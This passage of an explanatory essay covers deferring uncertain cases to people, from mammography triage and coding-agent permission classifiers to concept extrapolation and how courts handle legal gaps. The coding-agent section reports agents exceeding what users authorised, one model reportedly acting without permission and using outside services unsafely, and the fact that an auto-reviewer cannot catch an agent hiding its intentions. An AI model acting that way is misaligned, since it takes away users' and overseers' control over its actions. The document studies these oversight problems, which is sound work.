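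The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The model then chose appropriately between answering and abstaining on 78 per cent of questions, up from 60 per cent before training. But the trained model got fewer questions right when it could abstain, 41 per cent compared with 51 per cent when it had to answer. For the larger Qwen2.5 7B, the drop was smaller, from 61 to 57 per cent.

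Park and colleagues also tested whether the skill extends to new knowledge. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia only. On the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, compared with 0.93 on trivia, so the model's "yes" and "no" replies distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than before. But the replies were correct on only 49 per cent of questions, down from 54 per cent, because the model's threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. Correcting the threshold would require labelled questions about the new subject.

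## Handing the refused cases to people

When a language model flags a doubtful answer, a person has to check it. Reviewers make mistakes, get tired and have other work, so how much a refusal helps depends on them as well as on the model.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule compares the machine's chance of error with a set loss for refusing. It doesn't ask whether the person who receives the case will do any better. Learning to defer does, because the designers train the system together with a model of the expert's own errors. A classifier gives the answers, and a rejector r decides who handles each input: r(x) is 1 if the expert gets input x and 0 if the classifier answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) states what training should minimize, which is the average of

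(1 − r(x)) × (1 if the classifier is wrong, else 0) + r(x) × (1 if the expert is wrong, else 0).

The best rejector hands over an input whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The input the classifier is most likely to get wrong may therefore be the wrong one to hand over. Suppose a hospital has 300 chest X-rays of three kinds, and a doctor has time to read 100 of them.

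| 100 X-rays of each kind | Machine's errors | Doctor's errors | Change if the doctor reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Clear, with an old scar | 15 | 2 | −13 |
| Clear, no scar | 3 | 5 | +2 |

The machine makes 58 errors if it answers everything. A confidence threshold would send the blurred images to the doctor, and the total would rise to 63. If the doctor read the images with scars instead, the total would fall to 45. Nobody can see much in a blurred image, but the doctor may know about the scar from the patient's file. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) uses medical records as an example of information that an expert may have access to and the machine may not.

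The simplest way to build such a system is to train the classifier first, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and then give each input to whichever has the higher estimated probability of being right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) argues that the classifier then never adapts to the expert's strengths and weaknesses, and illustrates this with two groups of cases. Suppose 70 of 100 patients belong to one group and 30 to another, and the classifier is too simple to learn both groups. It can learn one perfectly but has to guess about the other. The expert is always right about the larger group and guesses about the smaller. A classifier trained by itself learns the larger group, because that minimizes its average error. About 15 of the other 30 patients then get a wrong answer, because both the classifier and the expert are guessing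 about them. With joint training, the classifier learns the smaller group, the expert handles the larger one, and together they make no errors.

Because of this specialization, the jointly trained classifier gets about 35 patients wrong if the expert leaves, compared with 15 for the classifier that trained alone.

Designers also need records of the expert's past decisions along with the right answers, but often only one member of a team has judged each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore trains a single model of the whole team's errors, with the expert's identity as one of its inputs.

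None of this detects novel inputs. If an X-ray is unlike any in the training data, both estimates may be wrong, and the system may keep a case it should hand over. A separate novelty detector could send such cases to the doctor, but it would not show that the doctor is any better at them than the system.

### Screening for breast cancer

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. They find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so nearly all of their work is confirming that nothing is wrong.

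One design for reducing it, which its developer Vara (2026) calls decision referral, lets the software decide the exams on which it is very confident and leaves the harder ones to a radiologist. A "safety net" also looks for exams that show cancer. Vara and the University of Lübeck later studied about half a million women in the German screening programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while about the same share of women had to come back for further tests.

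A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a bolder version on 31,301 women. The software declared low-risk exams normal without anyone looking at them, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The team compared this with ordinary double reading of all the exams. The figures come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* and from the trial's abstract, as reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer. The last number is calculated from the reported increase of 14.8 per cent.

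| | Two radiologists for every exam | Software first, two radiologists for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | about 5.5% |

The radiologists' workload fell by 64 per cent. The new method found about 30 more cancers and called back about 220 more women, or about seven for each extra cancer, which is close to the ratio in ordinary reading. However, the call-back rate did not meet the trial's test for being acceptably close to the old one. If the software wrongly clears an exam, no radiologist can correct the error before the next round of screening.

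Such misses show up as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counts them in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In this trial a person read every exam. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10 for risk, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity* reports 44 per cent less reading and 29 per cent more cancers found, with no increase in false positives.

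HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). The difference is small enough to be chance, so the trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI is not meaningfully worse at preventing interval cancers. Ordinary double reading is itself an imperfect standard, and found only 73.8 per cent of the cancers in its group, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

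These results may not carry over to other clinics. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, found that the accuracy of such software varied widely between studies, with no identified cause. It recommends that each programme test the software on its own patients, and finds no evidence yet for replacing radiologists altogether.

People can also overrule the software when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 British women to test replacing one of the two readers with AI. When a case needed arbitration, one of 22 human readers made the final decision, following the usual procedure. They overruled many false alarms, but they also overruled the software when it had correctly flagged some women whose cancers doctors found only later.

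The opposite mistake is to adopt whatever the machine suggests. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which showing people a machine's confidence score sometimes biased their decisions. In ordinary double reading, two radiologists read the same scan without seeing each other's verdicts. If each misses a quarter of cancers and their misses are independent, together they miss only about 6 per cent, but if the second reader copies the first, they still miss 25 per cent.

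### Permission requests in coding agents

Coding agents write software and run commands on their users' computers. Some commands delete data or send it to outsiders, so agents have usually asked the user before running anything their settings do not already allow.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of its permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they do read some of what it shows them. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve almost all of them.

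An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But if approval becomes a habit, one would expect refusals to drop within a session.

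Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It let 116 through, and the testers caught just 6 of those, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped only 943 dangerous commands. The commands that got past the classifier were also unusually hard for people to notice, and under learning to defer, such cases should not be handed to people.

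Frequent requests for approval also lead people to turn the safeguard off. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default on several of its plans. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions.

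OpenAI introduced a similar system for its agent Codex in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. A second agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

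Three questions are much easier to consider carefully than 720, but the user now sees only what the automated reviewer catches. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes does not authorize overwriting a project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer does not protect against an agent that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

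A reviewer, human or automated, can only help with questions the agent asks. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which it went ahead with tasks without the user's permission and sometimes used outside services even when that might be unsafe.

### When reviewers correct half of the errors

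In the earlier example of 100 inputs, 8 of the learner's 12 errors were among its 20 least confident cases. Suppose it hands those 20 cases to a reviewer. A perfect reviewer corrects all 8 errors, leaving only the 4 on the other 80 inputs. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors in the 20 cases leaves 8 in total. The table assumes that each review takes three minutes.

| Cases handed over | Errors left, perfect reviewer | Errors left, half corrected | Review time | Time per corrected error, half corrected |
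|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | none | |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 50 | 1 | 6.5 | 2.5 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 | 0 | 6 | 5 hours | 50 minutes |

A designer with a perfect reviewer can reduce errors as far as desired by handing over more cases, but the weaker reviewer leaves at least 6 errors even after looking at everything. If a reviewer caught errors at the rate Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, an hour spent on the 20 cases would correct about one error and leave 11.

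The reviewer can also make mistakes on cases the machine would have gotten right, which here are 12 of the 20. If the reviewer gets 2 of those wrong, the total rises from 8 errors to 10, so an hour's work has removed only 2 of the original 12 errors.

Giving a reviewer more cases can make the final results less accurate as well as slower. Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the errors among 20 cases but, through fatigue, only 30 per cent among 50. Handing over 50 cases leaves 8.7 errors on average, compared with 8 when handing over 20. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) makes the decision to defer depend on how much work the expert has already done. The system models the expert's decline with fatigue curves based on psychological research, and it outperformed earlier methods on several datasets. Its performance in practice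 would depend on how well those curves fit the actual reviewers.

Sending cases to people can also cause delays. *Operating Imperfect AI* points out that most organizations have a fixed team of experts who can handle only so many cases an hour, so the system should consider the current queue as well as whether it or the expert is better at the task. In the simplest queue model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary at random, a team that can review 20 cases an hour finishes a case an average of 6 minutes after it arrives if 10 come in each hour. The average rises to 30 minutes if 18 come in, and to an hour if 19 do. When the queue is long, the system should keep cases on which the expert is only slightly better. That may be the best use of a clinic's time, but it means that whether a doctor looks at a patient's X-ray depends partly on how many other patients came in that day.

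## Extending a concept to new situations instead of refusing

Reviewers can keep up with refused cases only while such cases are rare, and refusals become more common as the world changes. Suppose a classifier refuses every kind of input its training data lacked, and new kinds replace 1 per cent of the remaining familiar inputs each month. Without retraining, it would answer 55 per cent of inputs after five years and 30 per cent after ten.

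Stuart Armstrong, who devised the radioactive burrito, works on an alternative called concept extrapolation, in which the system looks for reasonable ways to extend a concept to the new situation and then chooses among them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he argues that nobody will ever have perfect training data, and that the concepts behind a system's goals constantly break down as its picture of the world changes, which he calls model splintering. If he is right, a system that can only refuse will become less and less useful. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer Armstrong co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) go further and call the skill necessary for AI alignment.

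Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a test called HappyFaces. Its labelled pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". A classifier could fit every label using either the expression or the text, as with the tanks and the weather. A second, unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". The program has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for text.

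An abstaining classifier could request a label for each mixed picture. A program that has both classifiers needs only one such label to tell which classifier people meant, and it can then label the other pictures itself. KWIK learners save queries in the same way, but enumerating rules is impractical for neural networks, so the program has to find a few good rival classifiers. Rejectron also searches for rivals that disagree on unlabelled inputs, but it uses them only to decide which inputs to refuse.

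### When a concept has one extension

In Armstrong's toy formalism for model splintering, a world model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. When the system adopts a new model with different features, it translates between the two sets of features and checks whether their probabilities match.

Armstrong's example is a gas. The old model describes it by pressure, volume and temperature, which the ideal gas law relates, and the new model describes it by the motions of its molecules. Averaging over the molecules translates the new description into the old. If the predictions match exactly, the new model only adds detail and the old concepts carry over unchanged. Usually the match is approximate, because real molecules take up space and attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for both effects. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C, its predicted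 pressure differs from that of the ideal gas law by less than half a per cent in a 24-litre container but by about 11 per cent in a one-litre container. Armstrong suggests measuring how much two models differ in typical environments.

He isn't sure the formalism is useful. It can describe any change of world model, whether extrapolation is easy or hopeless, so it does not predict which kind a system will face. He considers that mostly a question for experiments.

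According to Armstrong, an extension is easiest to identify when the old concept approximated a deeper one. The concept of energy used before relativity, for example, has one clear successor in relativity. Temperature has at least two successors, the physical quantity and the feeling of warmth. The ancient Greek elements have no real successor in physics, although the prediction that a stone sinks in a pond still holds. He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because a wide gap separates people from other living animals. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the boundary would be much harder to draw.

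Which extensions matter also depends on the inputs the system receives. Armstrong describes pictures of two digits, one above the other, with pairs of zeros labelled "zero" and pairs of ones labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a rule based on any one curve of either digit would also fit the labels. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if the unlabelled pictures combine a zero with a one, and between left and right if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

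### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned this idea into a method called DivDis. In their running example, all the labelled cows stand on grass and all the labelled camels on sand. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network with two or more outputs, called heads, so that each head predicts the labels correctly.
2. During the same training, push the heads towards independent answers on unlabelled pictures from the new situation.
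3. Ask for the labels of a few pictures on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

A cow in the desert would separate an animal classifier from a background classifier. Training minimizes

error on labelled data + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ × (departure from the expected mix of labels),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It is zero when the heads are independent, and it is high when they always agree or always disagree. Lee and colleagues chose it because a head that always contradicts another may rely on the same feature. The last term discourages a head from giving every new picture the same label.

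Researchers tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, after removing every labelled picture of a waterbird over land or a landbird over water. In the worst group, such as waterbirds over land, DivDis was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8 per cent, and using labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0 per cent. Both networks had evidently learned to classify the background, so choosing between them helped little. On tumour images from a hospital outside the training data, DivDis was right 90.4 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods.

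Most of these experiments used 16 labels to choose between heads, though one was enough in a test that paired handwritten digits with vehicles. A person can sometimes choose without new labels by looking at a map that shows which parts of a training image each head relies on. In the digit test, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

### How often the classifiers should disagree

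DivDis implicitly assumes that the features it separates are independent in the unlabelled data. If 50 of 100 HappyFaces pictures are mixed, the text doesn't help predict the expression, and DivDis doesn't penalise the correct pair of classifiers for dependence. If only 10 are mixed, the text predicts the expression nine times in ten, so DivDis penalises the correct pair but not a wrong pair that disagrees about 50 pictures. D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input, so it works best when all of them are mixed.

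Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this independently. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the share of mixed inputs moved away from the share that suited the method. Replacing the best choice of architecture and prior training with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing only the unlabelled data, they could make one type of network succeed and another do no better than chance, or the reverse.

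Armstrong's group developed its own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which requires the designer to set a minimum share of mixed inputs. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a minimum of 10 per cent, ACE selects the 50 pictures most likely to get a "yes" from the first head and a "no" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently about only those 100, and repeats the selection as the heads change. The correct pair of classifiers has the lowest possible loss if the 1,000 pictures include at least 50 of each mixed kind.

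Averaged over six collections of images and text, ACE with a minimum of 10 per cent beat the other methods when 10 per cent of inputs were mixed. With a minimum of 50 per cent, it did best when at least half were mixed and poorly when fewer were. The designer therefore still has to estimate the share of mixed inputs. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they used the correct answers to decide what counted as noticeable, and a designer would not have those answers.

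### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the coin was elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent still plays competently but pursues the wrong goal.

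In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it any rewards in the new levels. The agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded the first 50 steps of each. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these recordings with situations that had or had not earned a reward in training, and produced two candidate goals, which matched "go to the right" and "get the coin". A person looked at one typical picture of success for each goal and picked the coin. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of that goal as the reward.

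The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads right | none | 55.50% |
| Standard training | none | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE, which pursues the average of both goals | recordings without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE with a chosen goal | the same recordings and one human choice | 71.70% |

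The first row shows that more than half of the coins lie in the path of any agent that keeps moving right. Standard training added less than 4 points to this, probably because the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. ACE with a chosen goal added 16 points. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent ignored while jumping against the right-hand wall.

This is good evidence that the agent's goal changed, but the title's claim of "solving" goal misgeneralization is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with real rewards for randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many misses came from a wrong goal rather than poor play. An agent with the same extra practice but the wrong goal would also have been a fairer comparison than the standard agent.

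More varied training can prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents learned to seek the coin anywhere if its position in training varied within the rightmost fifth of the level. But designers would have to suspect in advance that the coin's position mattered, just as the army would have had to suspect that the weather mattered.

ACE was proprietary when the CoinRun results appeared, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from the article alone. The 2025 article describes the algorithm, but only for image and text classifiers. Some of the same people worked on both articles, and Aligned AI paid for part of the 2025 work.

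### Choosing with nobody to ask

Armstrong calls asking a person a stopgap for current systems and does not expect it to work in the end. One alternative is to combine the candidate goals cautiously, so that doing very well on one cannot make up for neglecting another. Suppose one plan achieves 100 units of the first goal and 1 of the second, and another achieves 20 of each. The first plan scores higher when we add the units, by 101 to 40, but the second scores higher when we add their base-10 logarithms, by 2.6 to 2.

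This works only if some plan serves both goals reasonably well. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected using the example of a bank balance. Someone who wants a high balance today might want it high forever, or only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Both goals fit all the evidence so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, they are exact opposites, so their average gives no reason to do anything.

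Armstrong replied that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless there is evidence for them, as people do when they predict physical events. He argued that such reversals make a goal more complicated, that other human values do not behave that way, and that people would reject them if asked. He was also willing to hand-code a rule against them. He admitted that his cautious combination was a placeholder for a fuller method. The approach would therefore depend largely on prior assumptions about what people value.

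In some tasks, the cautious choice is clear. Daniels and colleagues used ACE to detect sensor tampering, a problem like the printed sandwich in front of the camera. In their test, an agent tampers only to hide a failure, so when one head predicts success and the other predicts failure, the right answer is failure. ACE outperformed DivDis on both datasets without using the suspect sensor readings, although a method that looks for signs of tampering in those readings did best.

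### When no candidate is right

Choosing carefully among the heads does not help if all of them are wrong. Two heads could disagree about the lighting or the camera angle without either relying on the bird. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads that fit the labelled data can still disagree over unrelated features. Adding heads may not solve this, since Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement with more than two, even in tests that assumed the best head would always be chosen.

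Armstrong agrees that finding the right candidate is harder than choosing it. He imagines an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The goal "make videos like these" fits the data perfectly, and a powerful system might fill the universe with such videos. But he believes that, for a system with a good model of the world, "make real people happy" would be among the next simplest explanations, far ahead of anything about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He told AXRP that if the system were unsure which of those two goals was right, most of the problem would be solved. He has not proved that a system would get that far, and the bird and coin experiments do not test this, because the researchers already knew which two concepts they had confounded.

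All these methods also need material from the new situation before they can extend a concept to it. The CoinRun agent collected this by wandering through 50 levels, where falling into lava only ended the game, but a car can't safely explore blizzards that way. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing classifiers without a separate set of unfamiliar examples, but the training data must then show which features might stop occurring together. A system could also abstain at first and collect the refused inputs until it had enough to look for rival extensions. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, it would need about 1,000 refused inputs to find 100 that distinguish the candidates.

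More examples may not determine a single answer. Armstrong does not believe in a true essence of human values that a system could discover, and he points out that the fiercest disputes about human rights concern cases such as embryos. He argues that a system need not find a single correct extension, because many balances between, say, liberty and freedom from pain would make a very good world. That is plausible where people would accept any of several compromises. In the dispute over embryos, many people on each side would reject a compromise, and asking them for labels would only reproduce their disagreement.

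## Courts faced with cases the law did not foresee

Once somebody sues or is prosecuted, a judge has to resolve the case, even if lawmakers never considered anything like it. A court cannot leave a dispute about embryos open until people agree, for example. Legal systems have told judges to refuse to stretch the rule, to ask a body with more authority, or to use their own judgment, and many do all three, depending on the kind of case.

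### An aeroplane that was not a vehicle

A federal court convicted William McBoyle of moving a stolen aeroplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, in 1926, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The charge came under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which defined a motor vehicle as a car, a lorry, a motor cycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, and Judge Phillips (1930), in *McBoyle v. United States*, upheld the conviction on appeal.

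The Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year. In *McBoyle v. United States*, Justice Holmes (1931) conceded that "vehicle" can mean anything that carries people or goods by land, water or air, and that Congress had sometimes used the word for aircraft. But he reasoned that in everyday speech it suggests something that moves on land, as did everything else on the statute's list. He added that the wording followed earlier laws in several states, which could not be supposed to cover flight.

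Aeroplanes were well known by 1919, yet nobody mentioned them in the reports or debates on the Act. Congress may have left them out on purpose or may never have thought of them, and Holmes would not guess which. He wrote that a court should not extend such a statute just because a similar policy seems to apply, or because the legislature would very likely have chosen broader words if it had considered the case.

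Lawyers call this approach strict construction. The Court refused to extend the rule but still decided the case, in McBoyle's favor. A criminal court acquits by default when the prosecution cannot show that the words of the law cover the conduct, so the judge never has to leave a case undecided.

### Why criminal law accepts the gaps

The result can look arbitrary, because stealing an aeroplane does at least as much harm as stealing a car. Holmes defended it on the ground of fair warning. He doubted that criminals read the law before they steal, but he thought the state should still tell people what it will punish, in language they commonly understand.

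Strict construction also keeps the power to create crimes with the legislature. If judges could punish any act that resembled a crime, they would be defining offences after the act, when the accused could no longer avoid committing them.

A court's wrong refusal to extend a criminal law is also easier to correct than a wrong extension, which sends someone to prison under a rule that did not exist when he acted. If the court wrongly refuses, one offender escapes one charge, and the legislature can then close the gap for later cases. Congress added aircraft to the Act in 1945, 14 years after the decision. In the meantime, states could still punish the theft itself, because the federal offence concerned only transport across state or national borders.

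The Rome Statute (1998) allows gaps in the law even where the harm is much greater. It governs the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Article 22(2) requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. If the definition is ambiguous, they must interpret it in favour of the person being investigated, prosecuted or convicted. Under Article 22(3), conduct outside the Statute's definitions may still be a crime under international law, so another court may be able to punish it.

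Strict construction protects the accused only if judges apply it to the definitions of offences and not to the defences. A narrow reading of "self-defence", for example, would lead to more convictions, so the rule does not require judges to read every word of a criminal law narrowly.

Drafters can reduce gaps by adding an open category. The Rome Statute lists murder, enslavement, torture and other crimes against humanity, and ends with other inhumane acts "of a similar character". Judges applying this clause must compare a new act with the listed ones, which is close to reasoning by analogy, but the states that adopted the treaty authorized the comparison in advance. Such a clause may still cover less than its drafters hoped, as when Holmes read "any other self-propelled vehicle" in light of the cars and lorries listed before it.

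### Asking the legislature

The French revolutionaries distrusted judges because the higher courts of the old monarchy had issued general rules and obstructed reforms. In July 1790 the National Assembly adopted an article that forbade courts to make regulations and required them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. The article became part of the judiciary act of August 1790, and the procedure became known as the *référé législatif*. The procedure fitted Montesquieu's description of the judge as only the mouth that pronounces the words of the law.

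A second law that year made the referral compulsory if the new Tribunal de cassation had annulled two judgments in a case and a third court still decided the same way. The legislature then had to settle the meaning of the law. The tribunal could annul judgments that misapplied the law, but it could not impose its own reading on the lower courts.

*Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, a September 1798 report for a special commission of the Council of Five Hundred, one of the two legislative chambers, dealt with one such question from the Tribunal de cassation. The Tribunal, the country's highest court, was still asking what several articles of the inheritance law of January 1794 meant more than four years after the legislature had passed it, and families cannot safely divide an estate while such a question is open.

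Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, explained in 1801 why the system had failed. When courts found no law on a point or thought the law obscure, they had sent litigants to the legislature. The Tribunal de cassation had repeatedly condemned this practice as a denial of justice. General words always leave some cases obscure, so the practice could delay almost any lawsuit.

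Portalis also objected to the answers themselves, because legislators who rule on an existing quarrel know who will win. He thought they could be misled at least as easily as courts. He compared their rulings to the rescripts of the Roman emperors, which were replies to individual petitioners that were then treated as law. The revolutionaries had intended the *référé* to keep judges from making law, but it also let legislators decide cases.

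The Civil Code ended voluntary referrals. Compulsory referrals survived in changed forms until 1837, when a statute gave the Cour de cassation, the successor to the Tribunal, final authority on points of law after a second annulment.

### Asking another court

The European Union's procedure for referring legal questions, called a reference for a preliminary ruling, has lasted much longer. A national court that is unsure what EU law means, or whether an EU measure is valid, can suspend its case and send the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. National courts whose decisions cannot be appealed must normally refer the question unless the answer is already clear. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case.

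This arrangement avoids Portalis's objection to legislators in the courtroom, because independent judges give the answer, after argument and with reasons, but the delay remains. According to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, the Court kept 580 of the new references that national courts sent in 2025, the most in five years. Another 65 went to the EU's General Court, which since 2024 has answered questions in six areas, including value added tax and compensation for air passengers. The Court of Justice closed 561 references in 2025 and had 772 pending at year's end. At that rate, it would need about sixteen and a half months to clear the backlog even if no new questions arrived.

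An answer took 16.9 months on average, and the parties then had to wait for the national court to finish the case. Urgent matters, such as cases in which someone is in custody, can take a faster route, which averaged 3.4 months in 2025 according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. But the Court granted only four requests for it that year and refused eleven, and sixteen others lapsed.

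One answer from Luxembourg can settle many cases, which partly makes up for the wait. Italian courts sent 110 references in 2025, half of them in February. Gaudissart attributes the high number largely to the lawsuits that many foreign nationals brought against their removal, which raised the question of what counts as a "safe country of origin" under EU asylum law. Luxembourg's interpretation guides every court in the Union that faces the same question, and without it those courts might have given conflicting answers.

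The referral procedure relieves the national judge of deciding what an unclear provision means, but the Court of Justice still has to decide. It cannot refer the question to anyone else, and the EU's legislature does not answer questions about pending cases.

### The duty to decide

Article 4 of the French Civil Code makes it an offence for a judge to refuse to judge on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Under the original text of March 1803, which Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces from the official edition, such a judge may be prosecuted for denial of justice. The article is still in force, and *Les institutions judiciaires*, a French textbook, gives the present penalty as a fine of 7,500 euros and a ban from public office for 5 to 20 years. The penalty applies only if the judge persists after a warning or an order from a superior, and the textbook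 notes that it is hard to say who a judge's superior is.

The drafters met resistance from people who still held the view of 1790. In December 1801 the politician Mailla-Garat denounced the proposed powers of judges as an attack on the rights of citizens and the sanctity of the laws. Article 5 partly addresses this fear by forbidding judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. A judge must still fill the gap in the law, but only for the parties in court.

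Article 4 does not specify how judges should fill the gap, and it does not always require them to invent a rule. A civil judge can decide a case by dismissing the claim because the claimant has shown no legal basis for it, just as a criminal judge can decide one by acquitting. In practice, French judges have done much more than dismiss claims. Ricou (2015), in *Le silence au service de la production juridictionnelle du droit*, argues that they hold considerable power to make law and that the legislature's silence legitimizes it.

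Road accidents are a well-known example. The Code predates cars, and victims often could not prove that a driver had been careless. In 1930, in a case about a girl run over by a lorry, the Cour de cassation relied on a short phrase in the Code about damage caused by things in a person's keeping. It held that whoever has charge of such a thing is presumed liable, and cannot escape liability by showing that he was not at fault. The French judges extended old words to a new machine, which Holmes declined to do a year later in *McBoyle*. But nobody in the French case faced prison, and somebody had to bear the loss from the accident. Refusing to extend the Code would have left that loss with the girl.

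The Swiss legislature gave its judges more explicit instructions in Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* (1907). A court first applies any provision that covers the question by its wording or interpretation. If there is none, the court follows customary law. If there is no custom either, it decides by the rule it would make as legislator, following established doctrine and case law. An early American article, *Judicial Powers of Interpretation under Foreign Codes*, called the provision unusual and described it as a sign of a changed attitude to the nineteenth-century dogma that legislators and judges must have separate functions.

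Requiring a judge to state a rule that she would be willing to enact both empowers and restrains her. She may be tempted to make an exception for a party she pities, but she must consider everyone else to whom the rule would apply. Her rule does not become a statute, however, and the legislature can replace it.

Swiss criminal judges do not have the same freedom, because the Criminal Code allows punishment only for acts that a statute expressly makes an offence. Swiss judges must therefore fill gaps in the law when two private parties dispute a loss, but may not do so to punish someone.

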